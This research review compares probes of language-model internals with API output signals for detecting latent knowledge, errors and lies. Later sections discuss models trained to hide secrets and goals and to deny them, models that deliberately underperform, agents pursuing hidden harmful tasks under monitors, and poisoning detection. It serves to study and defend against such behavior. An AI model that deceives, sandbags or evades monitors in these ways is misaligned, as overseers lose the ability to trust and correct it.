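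The choice of baseline matters even more. Measured against a randomly chosen sample, which is right 13.3% of the time, majority voting recovers 84% of the probe's gain and P(a|q) recovers 87%. The greedy answer is the better baseline for an oversight study, because anyone with black-box access can get something close to it with no extra work. Adding the reference answer to the candidates raises the probe's accuracy to 32.0%, but an answer that never appeared in 1,000 samples will hardly ever have the highest probability. P(a|q) would therefore stay near 22.3%, and its share of the probe's gain would fall to about 10%.

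The same problem affects the 40% gap in K. If P(True) had a K of 0.60 and the probe had a K of 0.84, which is 40% higher, P(True) would reach 71% of the probe's K. But random scores would have a K of 0.50, so P(True) would gain 0.10 over chance and the probe 0.34. P(True) would therefore recover only 29% of the probe's gain. If the probe's K were also 0.84 for each model separately, P(True) would recover about 70% of the gain for Llama, where the gap is 14%, and about 10% for Gemma, where the gap is 57%.

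### Judging questions instead of answers

Other researchers had compared probes with output signals before *Inside-Out*. Gekhman and colleagues credit Orgad and colleagues with using a probe to choose the best of 30 sampled answers. In 2024, Kossen and colleagues proposed semantic entropy probes, which estimate from a model's hidden states how much its answers would vary in meaning. Training these probes requires no answer key because the model's own samples provide the target. Like semantic entropy itself, they probably miss mistakes that the model makes every time.

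Most later comparisons pool many questions and test whether a score can predict which ones the model gets wrong. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *GRADE*, include one among the baselines for their own method. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B on six datasets. One baseline adds up the entropy of the token probabilities over the model's answer. Another is a probe that reads the hidden states before the model starts to answer. Averaged over the three models, the AUROCs and the entropy's share of the gain over chance are:

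| Dataset | Token entropy | Probe | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (facts) | 0.622 | 0.742 | 50% |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 0.665 | 0.829 | 50% |
| HotpotQA (facts in several steps) | 0.562 | 0.802 | 21% |
| GSM8K (school math) | 0.610 | 0.737 | 47% |
| MATH (competition math) | 0.666 | 0.680 | 92% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 0.724 | 0.505 | none to recover |

The probe clearly beat entropy on factual questions with free-form answers, for every model. On MMLU, which Bowman and colleagues used for their sandwiching experiment, entropy won for all three models, and the probe did no better than guessing. The probe's AUROC there was near 0.5 but its accuracy was between 76% and 78%, so it probably predicted the more common outcome almost every time. This result is weak evidence for relying on APIs, because the internals contained more information than the entropy and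 this probe missed it. Wang and colleagues' own method, which analyzes gradients and therefore requires the weights, beat entropy on MMLU for all three models, with AUROCs of 0.758 to 0.838. The entropy score also used the finished answer, which the probe hadn't seen.

A probe that predicts errors from the question alone might simply detect hard questions. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* by training probes to predict one model's errors from another model's activations, such as Llama's errors from Gemma's activations. Across three models and five datasets, these probes usually worked about as well as probes trained on the model's own activations. One reason is that the models succeed or fail together on about 80% of factual questions.

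On factual questions where two models differed, a model's own activations had a small advantage. When Ashuach and colleagues added a 32-billion-parameter model to the comparison, the advantage was at most 0.034 in AUROC averaged over layers and 0.081 at the best layer. They found no consistent advantage in math. Activations from an embedding model were slightly worse than the model's own on factual questions and about as good in math.

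This suggests a workaround for closed models. A researcher could run an open-weight model on the same questions and train a probe on its activations to predict the closed model's errors, which requires only text from the closed model. Such a probe would help find questions that the closed model is likely to get wrong, but it wouldn't show whether the model had the answer, because a model can fail a question with or without having the answer internally. The results also don't undermine *Inside-Out*, because its probe had to rank several answers to the same question.

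### When the output holds nearly as much

The strongest challenge to the idea of hidden knowledge comes from a task with two possible answers. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave Qwen3 models a list of premises and a conclusion and asked for a YES or NO answer on whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. The rest differed from a valid one by a single edit, such as an added negation.

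The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, answered YES every time. Its text therefore contained no information about validity, but a probe on layer 18 had an AUROC of 0.964, even on logical structures absent from the probe's training data. Villuri and colleagues then subtracted the logit of NO from the logit of YES. An API that lists the log-probabilities of both tokens would provide the same number. This margin, which requires no training, had an AUROC of 0.887. It was generally larger for valid conclusions but never fell below zero, so the model always answered YES. A new cutoff, set on other logical structures, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Showing the model four worked examples had nearly the same effect.

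| Qwen3 model | YES–NO margin | Probe | Share of the gain over chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 0.887 | 0.964 | 83% |
| 4 billion | 0.979 | 0.989 | 98% |
| 8 billion | 0.980 | 0.989 | 98% |

Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier studies call hidden knowledge is already in the output logits, which goes further than their evidence. A badly placed cutoff can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because adding the same amount to every answer's score leaves K unchanged. P(True) is also almost the same kind of measurement as the YES–NO margin, and the probe still outperformed it. The tasks also differ, since a model checking a conclusion is given all the premises, while a model naming a bus manufacturer has to recall a fact. For the two larger models, both scores are close to the maximum, which leaves little room for a gap.

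A high average share can also hide a gap in the cases that matter most to an oversight study. The 4-billion-parameter model's margin recovered 98% of the gain overall. The model answered 82 of the 1,200 questions wrongly, and a probe gave the right verdict on 63% of those, so the activations still contained useful information about errors.

The margin recovered a smaller share of the probe's above-chance performance on a harder task, in which the model had to track an ant's moves on a grid and judge a claim about its final position. With two or three moves, the smallest model's margin had an AUROC of 0.587 and the probe 0.704, so the share was 43%. With four to six moves, neither was far above chance, at 0.538 for the margin and 0.581 for the probe. The researchers had chosen the wrong positions so that a false claim could not be identified from its wording alone.

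P(True) can also be misleading when it is read from lettered options. In the same work, replacing YES and NO with arbitrary letters sometimes reversed the larger models' margins. With one order of the options, the 4-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.03, so it nearly always gave the wrong verdict the higher score. Changing the cutoff cannot fix this. A researcher would have to notice the reversal on questions with known answers and switch the labels.

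When Villuri and colleagues asked the models to write conclusions instead of judging them, the visible text was enough to predict correctness. For the 4-billion-parameter model, ten simple features, such as length and completeness, predicted whether conclusions were strictly correct with an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for a probe on the hidden states. These models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to see in the text, so the result is probably weak evidence about fluent answers like "democratic" in the Lewin example.

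*Inside-Out* can't be dismissed in this way, but its probe's training data raises a related doubt. The right answers all matched the spelling of the reference answer exactly, while the wrong ones came from high-temperature sampling, which tends to produce odder text. The probe might have learned to prefer names that look like database entries. The added reference answers also look like that, so this preference could have inflated the 7.2% figure. A text-only classifier trained on the same examples would show how much of the probe's lead comes from such cues, but Gekhman and colleagues don't report one.

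### Larger models and reasoning models

Gekhman and colleagues tested only models of 7 to 9 billion parameters because sampling and grading 1,000 answers per question takes so much compute. Probes also work on larger models, at least for predicting errors. In *No Answer Needed*, Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using activations recorded after the model read a trivia question but before it answered. The probes outperformed black-box baselines and the models' own stated confidence, including on other kinds of knowledge questions. Because the activations come from before the answer, the probes may partly measure how difficult the question is, as Ashuach and colleagues' results suggest.

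*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detection methods on twelve models with up to 72 billion parameters. Two of the models were versions of DeepSeek-R1, smaller models that learned to reason from a larger model's output. Four of the six datasets were flawed because the prompt contained both the right and the wrong answer. On one of these, a simple comparison of the two texts reached an AUROC of 0.98 without using the model.

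The other two datasets gave very different results. On HaluBench, which has questions from several fields, two probes trained on labeled answers reached about 0.91, with an average of 0.879 across the twelve models. Methods that used no labels, including semantic entropy probes, scored close to chance. On RAGTruth, where answers have to agree with a source text, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57.

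These results are weaker evidence against output signals than they seem. Hussain and Kantarcioglu ran all 22 methods on only one model, Llama-3.3-70B. On the other eleven models, they compared the two probes only with SelfCheckGPT, which checks for contradictions between ten sampled answers. The datasets also come with labels for existing answers, so the tested models were probably processing text that other systems had written, and a model's uncertainty about another system's answer may differ from its uncertainty about its own.

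Evidence on reasoning models is thinner, but written reasoning can bring out some of what a probe finds. Villuri and colleagues' smallest model answered 90.2% of the logic questions correctly when it could first write up to 2,048 tokens, about the same as the 89.8% that the probe achieved from the activations without any reasoning. Calderon and colleagues, whose tests included GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, also found that reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model held but couldn't recall directly. The prompts in *Inside-Out* asked for the answer alone, so the models might have expressed some of the knowledge it classes as hidden if they had been able to reason first.

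*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studies reasoning while it is still under way in models that run their input through the same layers several times before predicting a token. Early in the model's reasoning, a probe on the hidden states predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.683, while a classifier trained on log-probabilities reached only 0.530. However, the output-based classifier reached 0.681 when it was also given features of the question. Adding information from the hidden states raised the AUROC to 0.734, but the 95% confidence interval for this improvement of 0.053 ran from −0.006 to 0.109, so the hidden states may have added nothing.

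Another test in the study included only answers in which the model had not stated its conclusion within the first 48 tokens. A text classifier using the visible words scored 0.770, and the probe scored 0.758. Only 45 of these 412 answers were wrong, so the test could easily have missed a modest difference. The comparison still matters for closed reasoning models because many providers hide the reasoning text that the classifier would need.

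### Labels and fair comparisons

The main objection to comparing a probe with P(a|q) or P(True) is that only the probe is trained on labeled answers. Gekhman and colleagues used 2,000 labeled questions to train the probe and about 200 more to choose the best layer. Some of the probe's lead might therefore come from the labels rather than from its access to activations.

Gekhman and colleagues removed test questions from the training data, so the training can't simply have taught the probe the facts. They also kept married couples from appearing in both sets, so the probe couldn't learn an answer from the same question asked the other way round. The probe also can't merely have learned which answers the model assigns high probability, even though the correct training examples were always greedy answers, because it would then have ranked the answers that never appeared in 1,000 samples near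 the bottom.

Gekhman and colleagues say they set out only to show that hidden knowledge exists, and that one successful internal method is enough for that. This is a good reply if the claim is that the activations contain information about which answer is right, because a linear classifier has no other source of information apart from surface cues such as spelling. But their definition requires the internal method to beat every external one, and they report results for only three external methods. They also tried asking the model to state its confidence in words, which worked poorly. A better prompt, or a classifier trained on several output scores, might narrow the gap.

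A fairer test gives the probe and the output-based classifier the same labels. In the looped-model study, which did this, the probe still clearly outperformed a classifier trained on log-probabilities alone, but most of its lead disappeared once the classifier could also use features of the question. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that adding the model's hidden states made a detector worse. The detector had AUROCs of 0.770 to 0.833 using 33 features from outside the model, and 0.748 to 0.793 with the hidden states added. The paper infers that the model doesn't know when it is hallucinating. A simpler explanation is that the 16,384 additional numbers made the detector harder to train. The hidden states also came from only four evenly spaced layers, and the paper acknowledges that the signal may be concentrated in another layer.

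The tests that gave labels to both methods all measured how well a detector could tell whether the model's output was correct. They show that a researcher with labeled data should train a detector on the output signals and features of the question before concluding that internal access is necessary. But none of them tested whether a detector could pick the right answer from several answers to the same question, so they don't show that such a detector would have found "Volvo Buses".

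Probes don't always need thousands of labels. Gekhman and colleagues' probe did almost as well with 1,000 questions as with 2,000. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.693 from fifty labeled examples, well above its log-probability baseline. An oversight experiment with an answer key can easily supply that many labels, so the fair comparison there is between a trained probe and an output detector trained on the same examples.

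## Experiments with planted secrets and known deception

When Gekhman and colleagues tested Gemma on the Volvo B58, the probe's ranking was both the evidence that the model knew the answer and the standard for judging the other signals. Researchers can avoid this circularity by planting the knowledge themselves. They train a model to keep a secret or pursue a hidden goal, and to deny it when asked. They then give various tools to an auditor who doesn't know the secret and count how often the auditor finds it. Researchers call a model built this way a model organism, a term borrowed from biology. The "quirky" models that made errors whenever "Bob" appeared in the prompt are an early example.

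### Three planted secrets

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of secret-keeping model. A "Taboo" model gives hints about a word, such as "gold", without ever saying it. The word does not appear in the training conversations, so the model had to infer it from the hints. A "User Gender" model gives advice suited to a woman (or, in another version, a man) but denies knowing the user's gender. The third model receives an extra instruction in Base64, an encoding that makes text unreadable at a glance, and follows the instruction without ever revealing it. The first two are versions of Gemma 2 9B, and the third is a version of Llama 3.3 70B.

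The auditor was another language model, smaller than the one it audited. It read one exchange with the secret-keeper and the output of one tool, then guessed. It had one guess at the word or the gender. For the instruction it had five, and GPT-4 scored the closest one for similarity in meaning. When the prompt demanded the secret outright, the results (in percent) were:

| Tool given to the auditor | Needs internals? | Secret word | Coded instruction | User's gender |
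|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| A new answer at high temperature | no | 1.6 | 23.0 | 59.8 |
| Starting the model's reply for it | no | 4.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |
| Having the model write the user's turn | no | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |
| Logit lens | yes | 4.1 | 21.4 | 66.2 |
| Activations matched to tokens | yes | 2.8 | 52.2 | 57.9 |
| Sparse autoencoder descriptions | yes | 1.4 | 26.3 | 87.0 |

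The logit lens converts a middle layer's hidden state into token scores, using the step that the model normally applies to its final hidden state. A sparse autoencoder splits activations into features that a person or a model can describe in words.

A text-based method scored highest in every column. For the user's gender, the best text-based method gained 47 points over the bare exchange, about 130% of the 37 points gained by the best internal method. For the coded instruction, the text-based gain was more than twice the internal one. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that the internal methods did worse because a model can refuse a direct demand without using its secret, in which case the activations may contain no trace of the secret.

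The result changes when the prompts are ordinary requests, such as asking the Taboo model for a hint. With these prompts, the auditor guessed the word 42% of the time from the exchange alone and 85% of the time with the best internal method. For gender, the rate rose from 52% to 85%. Cywiński and colleagues didn't test the text-based tools on these prompts, so their statement that such tools performed best in all settings applies only to direct demands. For the Taboo word, the highest success rate in the study came from activations.

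None of the tools used log-probabilities. The closest to a gray-box signal was the high-temperature answer, which helped a little, mostly because the less coherent text sometimes contained clues such as gendered emojis. The two strongest tools count as black-box because they need only text, but they require more control over the conversation format than a standard chat service gives.

### Concealment that the researchers did not plant

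Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied models that already concealed knowledge, rather than training models to do so for an experiment. Chinese developers train their models to censor subjects such as the Tiananmen protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. Qwen3 models often give false answers about these subjects but occasionally answer correctly, so they have at least some of the knowledge. From 960 candidate questions, the researchers kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately and reserved 90 of them for testing. They graded the answers against more than 1,500 facts taken from the answers of an uncensored model, GPT-4.1-mini, and checked with another model.

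Repeated sampling recovered some of what the models withheld. Pooling ten ordinary answers from Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the smaller of the two main models, recovered 26% of the facts. After the model was fine-tuned on honesty examples unrelated to the censored subjects, the same procedure recovered 73%. The training can't have taught the model these facts, so ten samples from the original model had missed most of the facts it could produce.

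Two text-based methods also worked well. One dropped the markup that separates user from assistant, so that the model continued the text as a document. The other filled the conversation with truthful answers to unrelated questions. Both also worked on three much larger censored models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B. Having the model write the user's turn was the best method for planted secrets, so an auditor who chose tools by that record would have tried it first, but it made answers less honest in both Qwen3 models.

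A text-only method also detected false answers well. Casademunt and colleagues showed the censored models their own answers as if another model had written them and asked whether the answers were accurate. The models judged them almost as well as GPT-4.1-mini did. A linear probe did about as well as this method on the smaller model and worse on Qwen3-32B, though it took less compute.

However, the choice of questions favored text-based methods. Casademunt and colleagues preferred questions that drew a mixture of true and false answers over questions that the models always refused. They expect that on the refused questions, removing the refusal direction from the activations, which requires access to the weights, would have easily beaten the other methods.

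### An agent that investigates

Real auditors can ask more than one question and don't know in advance what kind of secret to look for. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) came closer to this situation in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as inventing citations about AI safety or giving Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 could chat freely with a model and use one other tool. It then listed ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. The agent ran 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

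With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools, all text-based, raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. In each, an auxiliary model wrote a varied set of inputs and gave the agent the results. The effect of white-box methods in AuditBench depended on how the models had acquired their behaviors and how they had learned to hide them. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) therefore oversimplifies when it cites AuditBench as a case where these methods did not help an auditing agent.

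Some models learned a behavior from documents describing it, others from example conversations. All of them then had weaker or stronger secrecy training, which taught them not to confess. For models trained on documents with the weaker secrecy training, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models trained on conversations with the same secrecy training, they made almost no difference. With the stronger secrecy training, they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 points. No tool of any kind added more than 2.1 points in the hardest group, which was trained on conversations with the stronger secrecy training.

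Individual cases vary even more. The agent discovered one model's skepticism of AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs by chatting with the model, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and in 14 with a tool that describes activations in plain language. With the best text-based tools, it succeeded in 15.

These figures measure the agent as well as the tools. A tool that steered the activations toward honesty led models to report misbehavior they had never learned. The agent wasted effort on these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%. In another case, the sparse autoencoder pointed to features about programming contests, but the agent didn't recognize that they were directly relevant to the hidden behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore show that internals are hard to use, not that they hold no extra information.

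### Detecting lies in single answers

Detecting lies is easier than investigating a model, since a detector only has to score one answer. Lie detection is also the task on which researchers have compared log-probabilities with probes most directly. The best-known probe, from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), separated honest from deceptive answers with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat, it caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers.

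Later work has weakened this result. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the experiment and found an error in the published code for setting the threshold. Correcting it lowered the detection rate to 73.2%. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) adds that the deception in Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' datasets was visible in the transcript or in the model's written reasoning, as they had acknowledged, so someone with only the text could have spotted it too.

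In 2025, Parrack and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter measure, the "black-to-white boost", which is how much a text monitor improves when it is also given the probe's scores. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that Parrack and colleagues found a weak boost, and a negative one on a dataset where the text already settled whether the statements were true. Hollinsworth and colleagues list the same study among those where probes did at least as well as text monitors. The two descriptions are compatible, because a probe can perform as well as a text monitor and still add little information to it.

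A probe's performance also depends heavily on how it is trained. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B. The wording of the instructions to be honest or deceptive used to produce the training activations explained 70.6% of the variation in performance. Across ten deception datasets, a probe with the standard wording had a mean AUROC of 0.689, and the best single alternative reached 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each dataset afterwards raised the mean to 0.797, but doing this in practice would require knowing what kind of deception to expect. Probes trained on part of each dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore contained far more information than the general-purpose probes recovered, so an API signal that matches such a probe may still capture much less than the activations contain.

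Cooney and colleagues compared two probes with a detector that uses only log-probabilities. After a suspicious answer, the detector sends the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions, records how much more probable "yes" is than "no" for each, and passes the 50 numbers to a trained classifier. Anyone with access to log-probabilities for both words could use this method. One probe follows Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, and the other reads the model's activations when it answers "did you lie?" They tested all three methods on models instructed to lie and on 13 models they had trained to hide something. The table gives median balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared), with AUROC in brackets.

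| Detector | Instructed lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| 50 questions, log-probabilities | 0.85 (0.93) | 0.50 (0.62) |
| Goldowsky-Dill-style probe | 0.85 (0.91) | 0.52 (0.75) |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 (0.87) | 0.65 (0.75) |

Log-probabilities detected instructed lies as well as activations did. On trained lies, their AUROC gain over chance was about half that of the activation probes. A fourth detector, a language model that read the written reasoning, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies. It had an advantage because the researchers had used the reasoning to check that the models held their secrets.

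Cooney and colleagues also tried the 50-question detector with the same questions but with internal activations instead of log-probabilities. Its median balanced accuracy across the models instructed to lie fell from 0.81 to 0.76.

### When identical words are true or false

*Telling FIBS*, the most recent of these studies, reports much better results on most of the same trained models. Hollinsworth and colleagues collected 163,016 transcripts in which the context alone shows whether the final statement is false. They trained several kinds of probe on these transcripts and tested the probes on cases where the transcript doesn't show whether the statement is false. In one test, two models use the same words to deny having a particular hidden goal, but only one is lying, so a monitor that sees only the text cannot tell which.

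Token probabilities can detect deception about as well as probes of a model's internals. As a baseline, Hollinsworth and colleagues asked the model whether it had answered truthfully, then subtracted the log-probability of the reply denying deception from that of the reply admitting it. This "self-report" score needs no training. Across eight models, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues, it had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the largest probe.

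This is the best result for log-probabilities in the planted-secret literature. It uses the log-probabilities of only two tokens, so a short list of log-probabilities would be enough whenever both tokens appear on it. However, the researchers made the cases clearer by keeping only lies that a monitor of the written reasoning flagged and honest denials that it didn't. They also removed the reasoning from the context and made the model reply immediately, which may not be possible with a closed reasoning model.

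A second test resembles a sandwiching experiment more closely. Hollinsworth and colleagues took questions from MMLU, the exam collection Bowman and colleagues used, and kept those on which a model chose the same letter ten times out of ten. They then added a hint meant to change the answer and checked whether a detector could tell when the new answer differed from the original. For Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters, the self-report score and the largest probe were both nearly perfect. The probe was better on Qwen3.5-2B and on two models from Nvidia's Nemotron-3 family. If the model in the Lewin experiment had known that the authoritarian group produced the most but been swayed by the conversation, a score like this might have revealed it. But the test covers only answers the model gives reliably without interference, which excludes knowledge like "Volvo Buses", which never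 appeared in 1,000 samples.

The self-report score was less useful for monitoring AI agents. In two simulated settings, agents had a legitimate task and sometimes also a hidden one. For each of the three largest models, the best probe caught more harmful steps than the self-report score or a text monitor at a threshold that flagged 1% of innocent steps. With Qwen3.5-397B, it caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a monitor built on Kimi K3, a large open-weight model. In one of the settings, the best probe's AUROC was 0.987 and the best text monitor's was 0.977, so methods with nearly equal AUROCs can catch very different shares of harmful steps when false alarms have to be rare.

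### Comparing a model with its earlier version

The methods so far examine one model. Two others compare a fine-tuned model with the base model it came from, using next-token distributions and no activations. The first is from Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*. They run both models over ordinary web text and, for each token v at each position x, calculate

Δ(v, x) = logit of v in the fine-tuned model − logit of v in the base model

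Researchers record the tokens whose scores increase most at each position and count which ones appear most often. The most frequent tokens show what the training was about. For example, a model fine-tuned on documents about baking may give "cake" a higher score even in unrelated text.

Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining, which uses a model's outputs, with an established method that finds tokens related to the fine-tuning from differences in activations. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens at every ratio of fine-tuning data to unrelated text that they tried, and an agent built on GPT-5 guessed the subject of the training more accurately when it had the Diff Mining list. In these tests, the outputs provided more usable information than the activation method did. On a model with 52 planted biases, the Diff Mining list included tokens related to about a third of them.

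An API that returned every log-probability would support the same ranking, since logits and log-probabilities differ only by a constant at each position. A list of 20 tokens would not, because it would omit the rare tokens that provide much of the method's advantage. Suppose the probability of "cake" in a sentence about trains rises from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000. Its log-probability has gone up by 4.6, which could be the largest increase in the vocabulary, but "cake" would still be too unlikely to appear on either model's list.

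In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) need much less. They look for poisoning, in which someone slips harmful examples into the fine-tuning data so that the model inserts a chosen name or sentence whenever it does a particular task. Their first stage runs both models on prompts from 141 tasks and measures how far the next-token distributions differ, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. This measure weights tokens by their probability, so rare tokens hardly affect it. The increase for "cake" would add only about 0.000003, on a scale from 0 to 0.69. Sun and colleagues found that the five most probable tokens were enough.

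The second stage uses only text. It samples answers from both models on the three tasks with the largest differences and searches for wording that recurs in the fine-tuned model's answers but never appears in the base model's. Sun and colleagues tested the method on 216 poisoned models, each trained on 1,000 harmless examples and 10 to 50 poisoned ones. They also tried using hidden states and attention activations to locate the poisoned task, but these did no better than the output distributions.

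Even the first stage could be laborious through an API. The base model writes the text and both models assign probabilities along it, so the fine-tuned model has to score words it did not choose. If the API returns log-probabilities only for newly written tokens, the auditor has to request one token at a time. With 4,229 prompts and up to 64 positions each, that could require about 270,000 requests. The API would also have to let the model continue a partly written answer.

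The need for the base model is a bigger obstacle. Someone who fine-tunes a closed model through an API may be able to query the starting model as well. To study a provider's own chat model, an outsider would need the version from before the training in question, which only the provider has. Both methods also identify what a round of training changed. They could show that a model had learned to favor a theme or a brand, but not whether it had stored the result of Lewin's experiment.

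### How closely planted secrets resemble real ones

Planting a secret can make it unrealistically easy to find in the activations. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the Taboo and User Gender models without any unrelated conversations. This biased the activations so strongly toward the secret that the internal methods were unrealistically effective on the Taboo model. The published version mixes in ten times as much unrelated chat. The activation method that Kocher and colleagues tested also got worse when the target model's training included unrelated text.

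A second problem biases these experiments toward text-based methods. To call a denial a lie, researchers have to show that the model believes otherwise, and they can show this only through the model's behavior. Cooney and colleagues point out that this is circular, because proving the hidden belief is already a kind of lie detection. Secrets that never affect the output can't pass this check, so the experiments exclude them, even though they are the secrets for which internal access would matter most.

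It is also unclear whether many planted secrets are beliefs. A model trained to deny knowing the user's gender may have learned only a set of responses. If so, its denial is not a lie, and a lie detector is right not to flag it. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of published models and found limited evidence that the models believed what they were supposed to be hiding. They tested the gender models on new prompts where the answer depended on the user's gender without asking about it, such as translations into a language with gendered verb forms. The version of Cywiński and colleagues' model that was meant to treat the user as a woman treated the user as a man 23% of the time. Cooney and colleagues' own gender models used the intended gender in 60% or 78% of cases, depending on the base model.

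Two results in *Telling FIBS* support this reading. One model had learned to do badly on math questions asked in English and to deny it. The probe barely detected its denials, with an AUROC of 0.63, but adding an example of the behavior to the conversation raised the AUROC to 0.93. Another model steered business customers toward a fictional cloud company but behaved normally with free users, and denied any hidden goal to both. The probe detected the denials to business customers almost perfectly but only 2% of those to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model's persona for free users "believes" that it has no such goal. If so, an auditor who tests a model in the wrong setting will miss the hidden goal, even with access to the model's internals.

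Censored models avoid the worst of these problems, and their results are somewhat reassuring for probes. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes mostly on artificial lies, then used them to separate truthful from false answers to Casademunt and colleagues' questions. The probes achieved AUROCs of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model, though the test excluded answers that a judge rated as neither clearly true nor clearly false. Hollinsworth and colleagues also assume that censored models would not flag such falsehoods, so text monitoring must fail if no other models are available. But Casademunt and colleagues found nearly the opposite when they asked censored models to judge their own answers.

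But censored models are also deliberately trained to withhold particular facts. The model that answered "democratic" in Bowman and colleagues' experiment was probably not trained to hide Lewin's result. If it had learned the result, it more likely just failed to produce it. Models trained to keep a secret routinely use it in hints or advice, so the secret already influences their output and the auditor only has to get around a refusal. A fact that a model can't recall may not influence its output at all. The near-perfect scores of text-based methods on planted secrets are therefore weak evidence of how well those methods would work on ordinary wrong answers. Comparisons on factual questions, such as *Inside-Out*, are a better guide.

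## Studies of closed models with log-probabilities, samples and embeddings

Researchers who study closed models have no probe to compare an API signal with, so they measure how well the signal predicts whether an answer is correct. They can't tell what share of the model's latent knowledge the signal recovers.

In the Lewin example, a low score for "democratic" would suggest that the answer is probably wrong, but it wouldn't show whether the model had learned the right one. These studies can still show how much information commercial APIs return and how much it costs to collect.

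### Detectors trained on lists of log-probabilities

Simple scores, such as the average probability of the tokens in an answer, leave out most of what an API returns. Suppose a model writes a token to which it gave a probability of 0.5. The remaining probability may be on one other token or spread over fifty unlikely ones, and the average is the same either way. Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2025), in *Learning on LLM Output Signatures for Gray-Box Behavior Analysis*, built a detector called LOS-Net that uses this difference. For each position in the answer, LOS-Net takes the highest probabilities in descending order, the probability of the token the model wrote, and that token's rank. A small neural network with about a million parameters turns the whole sequence into one score. It learns from answers labeled right or wrong, and afterwards needs only one request per answer.

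On Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, LOS-Net beat every simple, untrained probability score on all three tasks. The largest gain came on judging whether film reviews were positive, where Mistral's AUROC rose from 0.62 for the best untrained score to 0.95. Most of that gain came from training on labels, since a trained detector that used only the probabilities and ranks of the written tokens, and ignored the alternative tokens, reached 0.91. The alternatives mattered more on HotpotQA's factual questions. For Llama, the detector that ignored them did no better than the best untrained score, at 0.67, while LOS-Net reached 0.73.

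LOS-Net discards the tokens' identities, a flaw that Goldshtein and colleagues illustrated with "big", "small" and "huge". Their own detector, GURI, keeps them. It splits each candidate token's text into pieces with one fixed tokenizer, assigns each piece a fixed random list of 3,072 numbers, and averages the lists. A small network combines this average with the token's log-probability, and the rest of the design follows LOS-Net. Because the average depends only on the token's text, the same detector can handle models with different vocabularies, including closed models.

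Goldshtein and colleagues tested GURI on three open-weight models with 3 to 12 billion parameters and on GPT-4.1, a closed model from OpenAI. Both detectors used the ten most probable tokens at each position. For the open-weight models, each detector was trained on about 8,000 labeled answers. The table gives AUROCs. Those in the open-weight columns are averages over the three models.

| Dataset | Open-weight, LOS-Net | Open-weight, GURI | GPT-4.1, LOS-Net | GPT-4.1, GURI |
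|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.751 | 0.825 | 0.642 | 0.701 |
| TriviaQA | 0.764 | 0.799 | 0.725 | 0.718 |
| Natural Questions, with a source text | 0.648 | 0.749 | 0.655 | 0.736 |
| Mean | 0.721 | 0.791 | 0.674 | 0.718 |

Token identities helped in all nine combinations of open-weight model and dataset. On GPT-4.1 they helped on two datasets but not on TriviaQA, where the score dropped by about as much as it varies between training runs. The lower scores for GPT-4.1 don't necessarily mean that its log-probabilities contain less information. For the open-weight models, the researchers rescaled the log-probabilities using the full vocabulary, which the API doesn't return. GPT-4.1's answers also stopped at 50 tokens, while the open-weight models always wrote exactly 100.

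The reason the identities help is less clear. A random code doesn't indicate that "huge" is closer in meaning to "big" than "small" is. Codes from a pretrained model do contain such information, yet they gave slightly worse results in all nine combinations. GURI must therefore learn from the labels which tokens tend to accompany right and wrong answers. The rejected candidates were enough for this, since removing the identity of the written tokens did not worsen the results. The candidates may reveal the type of question, such as one that asks for a date, and the detector may learn which types the model often gets wrong.

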